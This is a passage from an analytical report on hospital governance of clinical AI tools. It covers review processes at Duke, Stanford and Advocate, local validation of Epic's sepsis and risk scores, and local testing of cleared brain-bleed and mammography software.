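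Duke's reviewers judge tools on clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, transparency and regulatory compliance. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* describes a guide that turns these principles into standard criteria, so that the verdict depends less on who reviews the tool. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review that uses Duke's scheme, explains that the first two of several evaluation phases are model development, with tests on past data, and silent evaluation on live data.

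The fast-track checklist shows what a team might bring to the checkpoint before go-live. For the sepsis score, this would include:

- results on prospective data, covering safety, efficacy and fairness
- a check against the charts of a small, representative group of patients
- an assessment of how data reach the software and how much is missing
- an analysis of what false positives and false negatives could do to patients
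- screenshots, training materials and a fact sheet for users
- a monitoring plan, with measures of performance and adoption, a recommended frequency, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool.

For software with FDA clearance, Duke adds configuration details and results from a test environment. Its checklist labels all these items "potential supportive evidence", so reviewers presumably have some discretion. They can also require a research protocol, approved by the ethics board, before anyone uses the tool on patients.

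The retirement criteria are the most useful item on the list because they make it harder for a team to relax its standards once someone's reputation depends on the tool.

Stanford reviews requests for tools in three stages, starting before most of the technical evidence is available. The first stage covers the need for the tool, its likely usefulness, its finances and its ethics, and the model does not have to exist yet. If the committee supports the idea, the second stage covers testing on Stanford's historical data, the computing infrastructure needed, and who will own the budget and the workflow. The third covers plans for a silent trial, then a "loud" deployment in which staff act on the output, and then monitoring. This order keeps the hospital from validating a model it could never use, but the first decision may rest on performance figures from elsewhere.

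### What these reviews catch besides inaccuracy

Callahan and colleagues published the outcome for each of the first six tools at Stanford, which makes theirs the most informative of the three accounts.

| Proposed tool | Patients affected per year | Financially sustainable without outside support | Example of an ethical concern | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries (peripheral arterial disease) | about 1,400 | Yes | Meant to find missed cases in non-white and non-male patients, but most of those screened would be white | Yes |
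| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | Unclear who would manage patients with high scores | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | May favour patients who already tend to seek care | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | No | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings | No |
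| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | Yes | Could raise patients' bills | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | about 2,700 | No | No test yet in a clinical setting | No |

The cancer tool failed because its staffing cost too much for the number of patients who would benefit. The plan relied on full-time nurses to contact flagged patients, and the tool covered only three types of cancer. Callahan and colleagues note that including other cancers could change the result. An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, because even a model that ranked every patient correctly would have needed nurses that nobody had budgeted for.

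Stanford estimates such effects with APLUS, a simulation program that combines a model's performance with the capacity of the staff who respond to it. Suppose a score flags 20 patients a day, five of whom would benefit from a visit, but the response team can see only eight. If the team picks patients at random, it will reach two of the five on an average day. A better model would help, but so would hiring another nurse or raising the alert threshold, and the hospital can use the simulation to compare these options before it spends any money.

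A score also needs to lead to an action. Stanford's reviewers diagram the workflow, showing each point where someone would act on the output. For the leg artery tool, a high score leads to a referral to the vascular clinic. For the calcium tool, the ethics reviewers asked who would be responsible for following up on the scores. The calcium tool did not advance, although it was financially sustainable and would have affected more patients than the leg artery tool. Callahan and colleagues do not explain why.

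For the sepsis tool, the projected cost of missed cases, such as longer hospital stays, was very high compared with the benefit of the cases it would correctly identify. Accuracy is only one input to this calculation, so a model with the same sensitivity might be worth running in a hospital with cheaper beds or a faster response team.

The heart attack tool illustrates a weakness in reviews of this kind. It did not advance because it would affect so few patients that the cost per patient would be high. By that standard, a tool for a rare emergency will usually rank below one for a common condition, even if it saves more lives per patient flagged. None of the three tools that needed outside funding advanced, while two of the three that could sustain themselves financially did, including the one for billing codes. Callahan and colleagues maintain that a tool does not have to pay for itself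 to be approved. Six cases are too few to contradict them, but the pattern is consistent with a process in which finances strongly influence decisions.

Stanford has since defined value more explicitly. Sharp divides it into "hard" value, which includes revenue, savings, shorter stays and fewer readmissions, and "soft" value, such as doctors' experience of their work. Stanford justifies its AI scribes by their soft value, because they have improved visits without increasing the number of patients seen.

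A review can also catch duplicate tools. Stanford's first stage includes a search for alternatives to the proposed model, and a committee with an inventory can see whether another department already has a similar tool. Neither Callahan and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues report how many duplicates their reviewers found, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### Conditions after approval

All three processes combine approval with monitoring, but they differ in how much measurement they require. At a later checkpoint in Duke's checklist, the team reports on the tool's performance on new patients, its clinical impact and how many staff use it. The team must also document any change to the inputs, interface, recommended thresholds or supported decisions that might alter the tool's regulatory status. This can help Duke catch a vendor's update if someone notices it.

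Stanford's monitoring plan states how often to check the tool and which measures to use. It covers both how the model performs and whether staff follow the workflow, and may require the team to retrain the model if performance falls below a set minimum.

Advocate relies on signed statements from each tool's business owner, who attests at regular intervals that staff are using the tool for its approved purpose, that the data and workflow have not changed substantially, that the benefits are appearing, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have emerged. The owner must also evaluate any specific risks identified in the original review, using metrics if they apply. High-risk tools need regular user training and a label that summarizes the tool and its review.

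A clinical leader can honestly sign such an attestation while the tool is deteriorating, because nobody on the ward would notice a loss of calibration like the one Kopanitsa measured. The attestation is better suited to faults that people can see, such as nurses using a score on patients the committee never approved it for.

### Written process and actual practice

Designers' accounts of a review process cannot establish that staff follow it. Interviews could help, but those behind FAIR-AI took place before the framework existed. In March and April 2024, Wells and colleagues interviewed 23 people at Advocate: nine executives and senior risk, compliance or legal leaders, four developers, five clinicians and five patients. The interviewees could only describe what they wanted from a framework. They wanted a person involved in every medical decision that uses AI, and attention to whether developers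 had tested tools on patients like Advocate's. Several also feared that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave the health system behind its competitors. Wells and colleagues do not report review times, so it is unclear whether FAIR-AI turned out to be slow.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes three kinds of governance found in other interviews, at academic medical centres: "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal". The differences reflected each centre's resources and infrastructure. So even some academic centres, which are better equipped than most hospitals, had no well-defined process.

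Joyce and colleagues drew on a workshop and calls with health system leaders, developers and regulators. They conclude that clear accountability for individual tools is "often lacking in practice", and that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks. They do not count the systems with these problems, and one of the three authors directs Duke's programme, though someone in that position has little reason to exaggerate the problems. The AHA survey also suggests that oversight weakens once a tool is running, since fewer hospitals reported monitoring most of their models after go-live than testing them for accuracy.

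In Stanford's own paper, Callahan and colleagues state that all AI systems under consideration will go through the full first stage, but they also report an exception. When Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics part, judging estimates of usefulness and cost unnecessary, and the project moved on to a pilot. This may have been sensible for a trial, but it shows that the people running a review can shorten it when they think the case is simple or the demand is strong.

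Health systems have published few figures on the outcomes of their reviews. Duke was managing 52 models in 2022, but that count does not show how often its committee refuses a tool. Stanford had assessed six tools by March 2024 and advanced two, and it had enough staff to complete about one assessment a month. Only one tool had gone through all three stages, so Stanford's paper reports much more about choosing tools than about what happened to them in use. A decision not to advance a tool is also less final than a refusal, because the team tells requesters what changes might alter its recommendation. Advocate gives the share of tools rated low-risk but not the number submitted, refused or retired. Each account describes a single point in time, and the details from 2022 and 2024 may no longer apply. In March 2026, Duke held a webinar on changes to its oversight policy, according to Duke Health's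 *News & Events*.

Reviews of the wider literature find the same imbalance between proposals and results. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) identified 19 governance frameworks, only six of which came from primary studies. They rated each framework from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Fourteen scored 3 or less for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored 3 or less for implementability, which includes the resources a framework requires and whether it would transfer to another organisation.

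Duke's 2022 framework scored 2 on both. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022), an account from University of Wisconsin Health, was one of the two exceptions on implementability, with a score of 6. These scores rate the documents, and Duke may run its process far better than it described it. But another hospital has only the document to work from, and in most cases it would not learn how many people the process needs or what to do if it doesn't have them.

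## Local validation of risk scores supplied by the records vendor

A committee reviewing a risk score from the hospital's records vendor often has little evidence beyond the vendor's own accuracy figures. Epic keeps its figures in documents that only people at customer institutions can open. But enough hospitals have tested Epic's scores on their own patients to show how closely Epic's figures match results at other sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 of these studies, with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

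### Epic's figures and the hospitals' results

| Epic score | Studies | Pooled local AUROC | Range of local results | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care (risk of death) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |

The deterioration score performed almost exactly as well in other hospitals as Epic had reported. A score for predicting deaths in intensive care also came close to Epic's figure (0.89 against 0.90), though only the Mayo Clinic had tested it. For the other three scores in the table, the pooled results were clearly below Epic's.

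Some of the studies covered unusual patients, so the comparison is less fair to Epic. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Another study covered only cancer patients, and a third took place in Switzerland. Four results came from general inpatients in US hospitals, three at Duke and one in Denver. They ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.73, so the readmission score probably ranks ordinary American inpatients about as well as Epic claims. A clinic that manages antibiotics at home should not use it, because it did no better than chance for those patients.

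The end-of-life score has a similar problem because two of its three studies covered only cancer patients. The third followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82, so a smaller gap remains. The sepsis studies all covered general inpatients, so an unusual patient group can't explain that score's poor results.

Hospitals need to test a risk score locally even when its average performance is good. Across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the deterioration score's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A threshold of 41 caught half the patients who deteriorated, with a PPV of 6%. Raising it to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but caught only 24% of those patients. Even if the AUROC matches the vendor's claim, a hospital can't use it to determine which of those thresholds would be workable for its nurses.

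### Version 1 of the sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of these while flagging 18% of all stays. About one in 38 flagged stays, 183 in total, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert is most likely to help.

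Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more than 67% of cases. It could not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

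Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told IHPI that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

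Version 1 also performed poorly in later tests. In the nine-hospital study that Malcom described, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The researchers suggested the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. That study supplied 87% of the patients in the pooled sepsis result of 0.65. The rest came from two Michigan studies with overlapping dates, so the pooled result is based on fewer independent tests than it seems to be.

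*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. For sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 15% and positive predictive value was 8%. For sepsis at any time in the visit or stay, the figures were about 42% and 31%. The second pair is much higher because it also counts alerts that came too late as correct. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

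### How a model can predict what doctors already suspect

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. This can make a model look much more useful than it is, in the following way:

1. A doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to judge how severe sepsis is).
2. The order appears in the record at once, often before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
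3. Patients with such orders are more likely to have sepsis, so a model trained on past records gives the order weight, and the patient's score rises.
4. The software alerts the doctor who placed the order.
5. The patient later meets the sepsis criteria, and an analyst who checks the records counts the alert as a correct early prediction.

Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. Epic's definition of onset probably made the leakage worse. If onset is the moment a clinician acts, the model learns to predict that action, and a test that uses the same definition will not expose the problem.

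Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met them. The researchers then recalculated the sepsis model's accuracy several times, excluding more of the later predictions each time.

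| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

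Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record holds less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first relevant order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, the earlier timing explains about 0.09 of the fall and leakage the remaining 0.06.

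Even so, a hospital planning to use the model for early warning needed the bottom row of the table, which Epic's figures did not include. Michigan could calculate that row because it had stored each of the model's scores with a timestamp and could match them to the times of doctors' orders.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital stays or emergency department visits to do so.

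Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system had retrained the model on its own patients. The researchers compared the systems using, for each one, the threshold at which its model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The numbers of flagged patients given below are calculated from the paper's figures.

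| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

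Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a similar check at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions before culture or antibiotic orders, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those before the first lactate order. The model's precision rose in the lactate comparison, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed, so the drop may not be due to leakage.

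Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. This is the best available comparison of the two versions, but it may slightly favour version 2. Version 2's alerts were live, so they could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after go-live, so this effect is unlikely to be large.

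### The threshold and the number of alerts

In Epic's own tests, version 2 had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. Three of the four health systems measured 0.83 or higher, and Michigan measured 0.82. A committee that only wanted to check the vendor's AUROC would have learned little from months of work. The local tests were worth running because they provided information that Epic could not have given in advance, including the threshold.

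A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught 60% of sepsis cases, the same share as a threshold of 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases, and with Michigan's, Emory would have received many more false alerts. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluation, which would have been too high for Michigan and too low for the other three hospitals to reach 60% sensitivity with the fewest alerts. Retraining probably adds to these differences because it gives each hospital a slightly different model. The score is also not a percentage risk, so staff cannot tell from the number alone what a 30 means.

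At the same sensitivity, the four systems would have had different workloads. Michigan would have had to evaluate nearly four times as many patients per 1,000 as MetroHealth. MetroHealth also had a higher PPV despite a lower rate of sepsis, because its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan.

One threshold may not suit a whole health system. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters was 9, which flagged 21% of them with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11%. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. The PPV was higher, at about 20%, but the score still flagged 36% of those patients.

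None of these thresholds accounts for how many alerts staff can answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studies this problem using Epic sepsis scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The health system was deciding whether to replace its rule-based alerts with the score. The paper finds that a threshold chosen from predictions alone does worse than one that also accounts for staff capacity, and that, of two models, the one with the higher AUROC can achieve less in practice. Stanford's APLUS simulation is one way to account for staff capacity.

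### The patients without a usable score

Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count. Some patients meet the sepsis criteria within that hour, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude those without a blood count. The excluded patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

Because of the exclusion, the model's sensitivity overstates the share of all the hospital's sepsis cases that it catches. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. At Emory, it caught about 54% of the total. The difference matters less in practice because the model could have given the excluded patients less than an hour's warning, and some were probably so obviously ill that doctors needed no alert. But a hospital that relied on the score to screen new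 arrivals would have a large gap in coverage where sepsis is most common.

A developer cannot predict the size of this gap because it depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the result. The hospital could narrow the gap by speeding up its laboratory, without changing the algorithm.

### Counting stays and counting predictions

Version 2 recalculates its score every 15 minutes, producing nearly 400 scores during a four-day stay. Most validations reduce these to one per stay, usually the highest score before sepsis or discharge. The alternative is to treat each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed within a fixed period, such as eight hours.

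Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for ten hours on Monday, falls, and rises again on Thursday, four hours before sepsis begins. Counting once per stay gives the model one correct prediction. Counting once an hour, and treating a prediction as correct only if sepsis begins within eight hours, gives it four correct predictions and ten false ones. The second count is probably closer to the experience of the nurse who checked the patient on Monday.

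*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a network of three Boston-area hospitals. Tufts was running version 2 silently, without retraining it, and the researchers used Epic's suggested threshold of 25.

| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
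| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The PPV falls largely because sepsis in the next eight hours is much rarer than sepsis at any point in a stay. The AUROC falls because two features of the per-stay analysis made the model look better. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which ignored any earlier false alerts. For patients without sepsis, they used the highest score from the whole stay, but those stays were short, with a median of under five hours compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alert.

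The figure of 0.62 is unusually low. Wong and colleagues found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Both studies tested retrained models, which may explain some of the difference, but the method of calculation may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission, starting two hours in, and averaged the results. They compared a patient in the third hour only with others in the third hour, so giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the AUROC.

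The studies agree much better on false alerts. With a 12-hour limit, staff at Wong and colleagues' four sites would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis. Over a whole stay, the number was four to eight. The whole-stay figure is the right one if the hospital uses the score to add a patient to a watch list, which happens once. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the hospital should plan for something closer to 21 to 35.

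Hospitals usually mute repeat alerts for a few hours to reduce interruptions. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts were muting later alerts that would have been correct and closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital therefore needs to test its muting rule together with the model, since a model that passed validation without muting may perform quite differently on the ward.

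### Which definition, and which patients

Sepsis has no single laboratory test, so every validation depends on a definition that a computer can apply to records. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same set of scores from 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition.

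A spread of 0.09 is wide enough to cast doubt on small differences between a vendor's figure and a hospital's. It could explain part of the 0.13 to 0.20 gap between Epic's figures for version 1 and Michigan's. But it cannot easily explain why the model did so badly before doctors placed their orders, because Kamran and colleagues used one definition throughout. The poor results in Houston were also based on a different definition, Sepsis-3.

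The choice of patients can matter even more. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits by people who went home. Most were plainly at low risk, so the model could easily rank them below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A similar mix of patients may have improved the model's results at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours. A hospital that intends to use the score on its wards should test it on ward patients, because an excellent AUROC across all encounters may be a poor guide to how well the score works for them.

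All three definitions can miss cases that doctors never recognised, and local testing does not fix this. Sepsis-3, for instance, counts a patient as infected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis went unrecognised, the alert isn't counted as correct, even though it might have saved the patient. Reviewing charts by hand can find some of these cases, but it takes far longer. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to check that their queries worked.

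### Checking for bias

Hospitals report testing for bias less often than for accuracy. The sepsis studies suggest this is partly because most hospitals have too few cases in each patient group to reach a conclusion about bias.

Wong and colleagues compared version 2's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. At Tufts, the model caught 63% of sepsis cases in White patients and 60% in Black patients, but there were only 77 cases among Black patients. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 percentage points worse for Black patients to about 8 points better.

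A hospital needs about 370 cases in a group to estimate sensitivity in that group to within 5 percentage points. Sepsis occurred in 1.9% of Black patients' hospitalizations at Tufts, so reaching 370 cases would take more than 19,000 such hospitalizations, or about a year of data from all three hospitals, and the Tufts study covered only 11 weeks. A hospital with a tenth of the volume would need about a decade, and the vendor would have replaced the model by then. At Mass General Brigham, the two critical access hospitals together recorded 102 sepsis cases in nearly six months, too few to divide by race.

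The difference by age is clearer. At Tufts, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so its true figure could be between about 22% and 48%, but even 48% is well below the older group's 67%. The AUROC, however, was higher for the youngest group (0.87) than for the oldest (0.75). Among young patients, the model generally scored those with sepsis higher than those without it, but most of their scores were still below a threshold of 25. Reviewers who compared only AUROCs to check for bias would have concluded that the model worked best for the youngest patients, even though it was most likely to miss sepsis in that group.

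The definition of sepsis can also bias comparisons between groups, and a larger sample would not fix this. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in one group and order fewer cultures for its members, a definition that relies on culture orders will miss some of that group's cases. The model may then look fair because its failures to flag those cases are not counted as errors.

Researchers can also easily blame a model's poor performance on population differences without testing that explanation. Ostermayer and colleagues attribute some of version 1's poor performance in Houston to a patient population that was 59% Hispanic and 26% Black. This is plausible, but they reported only how common sepsis was in each racial group, not how accurate the model was in each.

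### Which hospitals publish

Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the pooled figures too favourable. The figures could also be too unfavourable, because the failure of a well-known product makes a more interesting paper than confirmation that it works as advertised.

Some evidence suggests that Patel and colleagues' pool is missing both favourable and unfavourable studies. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) found version 1 moderately accurate at a five-hospital system, and better than the warning score already in use there. Patel and colleagues excluded preprints, which kept out this result, and papers that did not report an AUROC, which kept out the discouraging results from Houston. Neither exclusion was unreasonable, but with only three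 sepsis studies left, one more in either direction could have moved the average.

For version 2, the published evidence is more consistent but comes from few places. Tuttle and colleagues knew of three earlier validations, which together with their own cover six health systems, most of them large and academic. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025. Some of the others have surely tested it without publishing the results. Most of the published tests used a retrained model, and a small hospital may not have enough records to retrain one. At the rate of Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals, one such hospital would need almost three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends.

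More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Any of them could run version 2 silently alongside version 1 and compare the two on its own patients, if it had someone to extract the scores and define the cases.

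## Local testing of imaging software that a regulator has cleared

When hospitals have tested image-reading software themselves after a regulator cleared it, some have confirmed the developer's figures. Others have found that the software missed more than a third of brain bleeds, or that it flagged three times as many women after an update to the X-ray machines.

### What clearance rests on

Most clearances are based on tests of a few hundred stored scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, mostly in radiology. Among the devices with published details, 83% were tested only on retrospective data, the median sample was 300, and the median number of test sites was four. More than half of the devices had no published sample size.

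Aidoc sells widely used software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. According to Innolitics, the software's 2022 clearance relied on 220 stored scans from five US sites. The software had to reach 80% sensitivity and specificity, and it achieved 96.2% and 94.8%. Innolitics also reports a test of Aidoc's lung-clot software on 184 scans, about half of which showed a clot.

Developers add positive scans to a test set because they would otherwise need thousands of scans to find enough positives. But the resulting PPV is useless to a hospital. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two studies of Rapid ICH, another program for brain bleeds. PPV was 95.6% where half the scans showed bleeding and 44.7% where 12% did. Specificity was also lower in the second study (84% against 95%), perhaps because ordinary emergency patients have more old injuries,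 calcium deposits and other things that look like blood.

Clearance also does not establish whether the software suits a hospital's scanners and imaging protocols, or whether it finds anything the hospital's doctors miss. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed the FDA submissions in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* and concluded that clinicians need to oversee the devices because of gaps in testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the 510(k) route can perpetuate such gaps, because a developer may compare a new device with an older one that was itself poorly tested.

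### Brain-bleed software in three European hospitals

Three evaluations published in 2026 tested cleared software on consecutive emergency head scans. All three took place in Europe, whereas research in this field usually depends on US academic centres, though two of the hospitals are large city hospitals.

| Software and hospital | Scans (with bleeding) | Sensitivity, clearance / local | Specificity, clearance / local | Local PPV |
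|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid ICH, Esbjerg | 844 (63) | 90% / 87% | 94% / 74% | 21% |
| Aidoc, Geneva | 2,153 (331) | 96% / 84% | 95% / 94% | 73% |
| Aidoc, Stockholm | 3,902 (176) | 96% / 90% | 95% / 99% | 80% |
| Unnamed product A, Stockholm | 3,902 (176) | unknown / 61% | unknown / 97% | 51% |
| Unnamed product B, Stockholm | 3,902 (176) | unknown / 64% | unknown / 97% | 54% |

Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, found that version 1.0 of Rapid ICH caught about as many bleeds at a Danish hospital as its clearance test had suggested. But it raised 203 false alarms in three months. If its specificity had matched the clearance test, it would have raised about 45, and about 55% of all its alarms would have been correct. The false alarms were usually caused by thickening of the membrane around the brain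 or by calcium deposits, both of which become more common with age. Half of the patients were over 67. The software reported only whether it suspected a bleed, so the hospital had no threshold to adjust.

Version 3.0 did much better, with 96.2% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity in a series that Antulov and colleagues cite, almost the same as the 96.8% and 100% reported at clearance. Their own results for version 1.0 appeared more than four years after the scans, when the vendor had already replaced that version. Published evaluations are often out of date, so a hospital may need to test the version it runs.

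Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on the same scans in Stockholm, using the vendors' default thresholds. All three had FDA clearance and a European CE mark, yet two missed more than a third of the intracranial bleeds. Those two vendors asked not to be named, so other hospitals cannot use the study to avoid their products. A hospital cannot rely on the average across studies either. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* gives a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% across 51 studies, far higher than that of the two weaker products in Stockholm.

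Aidoc's software came close to its clearance figures in Stockholm but not in Geneva. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues ran the Geneva test with the software's output hidden (*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, 2026). Across the six studies of the software they compare, including their own, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 92%. None reached the 96.2% sensitivity in the 2022 clearance, although some may have used earlier versions. In Geneva, the software mostly missed small bleeds and thin layers of blood along the brain's membranes. It caught 98% of cases in which a patient had several types of bleeding at once, so a test set with many severe cases would raise its measured sensitivity.

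Local testing can also show how much the software helps a hospital's own doctors. In Stockholm, the doctor who read the scan first missed 24 bleeds, and Aidoc's software caught 17 of them while raising 39 false alarms. In Geneva, the residents missed 12, and the software caught six while raising 101 false alarms. That is about two false alarms for each extra bleed caught in Stockholm and 17 in Geneva. The same product could therefore be worth buying for one hospital but not the other, although the comparison is rough. Stockholm excluded patients with tumours, a common cause of false alarms, and Geneva judged its residents against senior doctors who had seen the residents' reports.

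### A software update in Aberdeen

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the service recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. DeVries, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a CE-marked program called Mia on 55,916 past screens from the Aberdeen area. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold.

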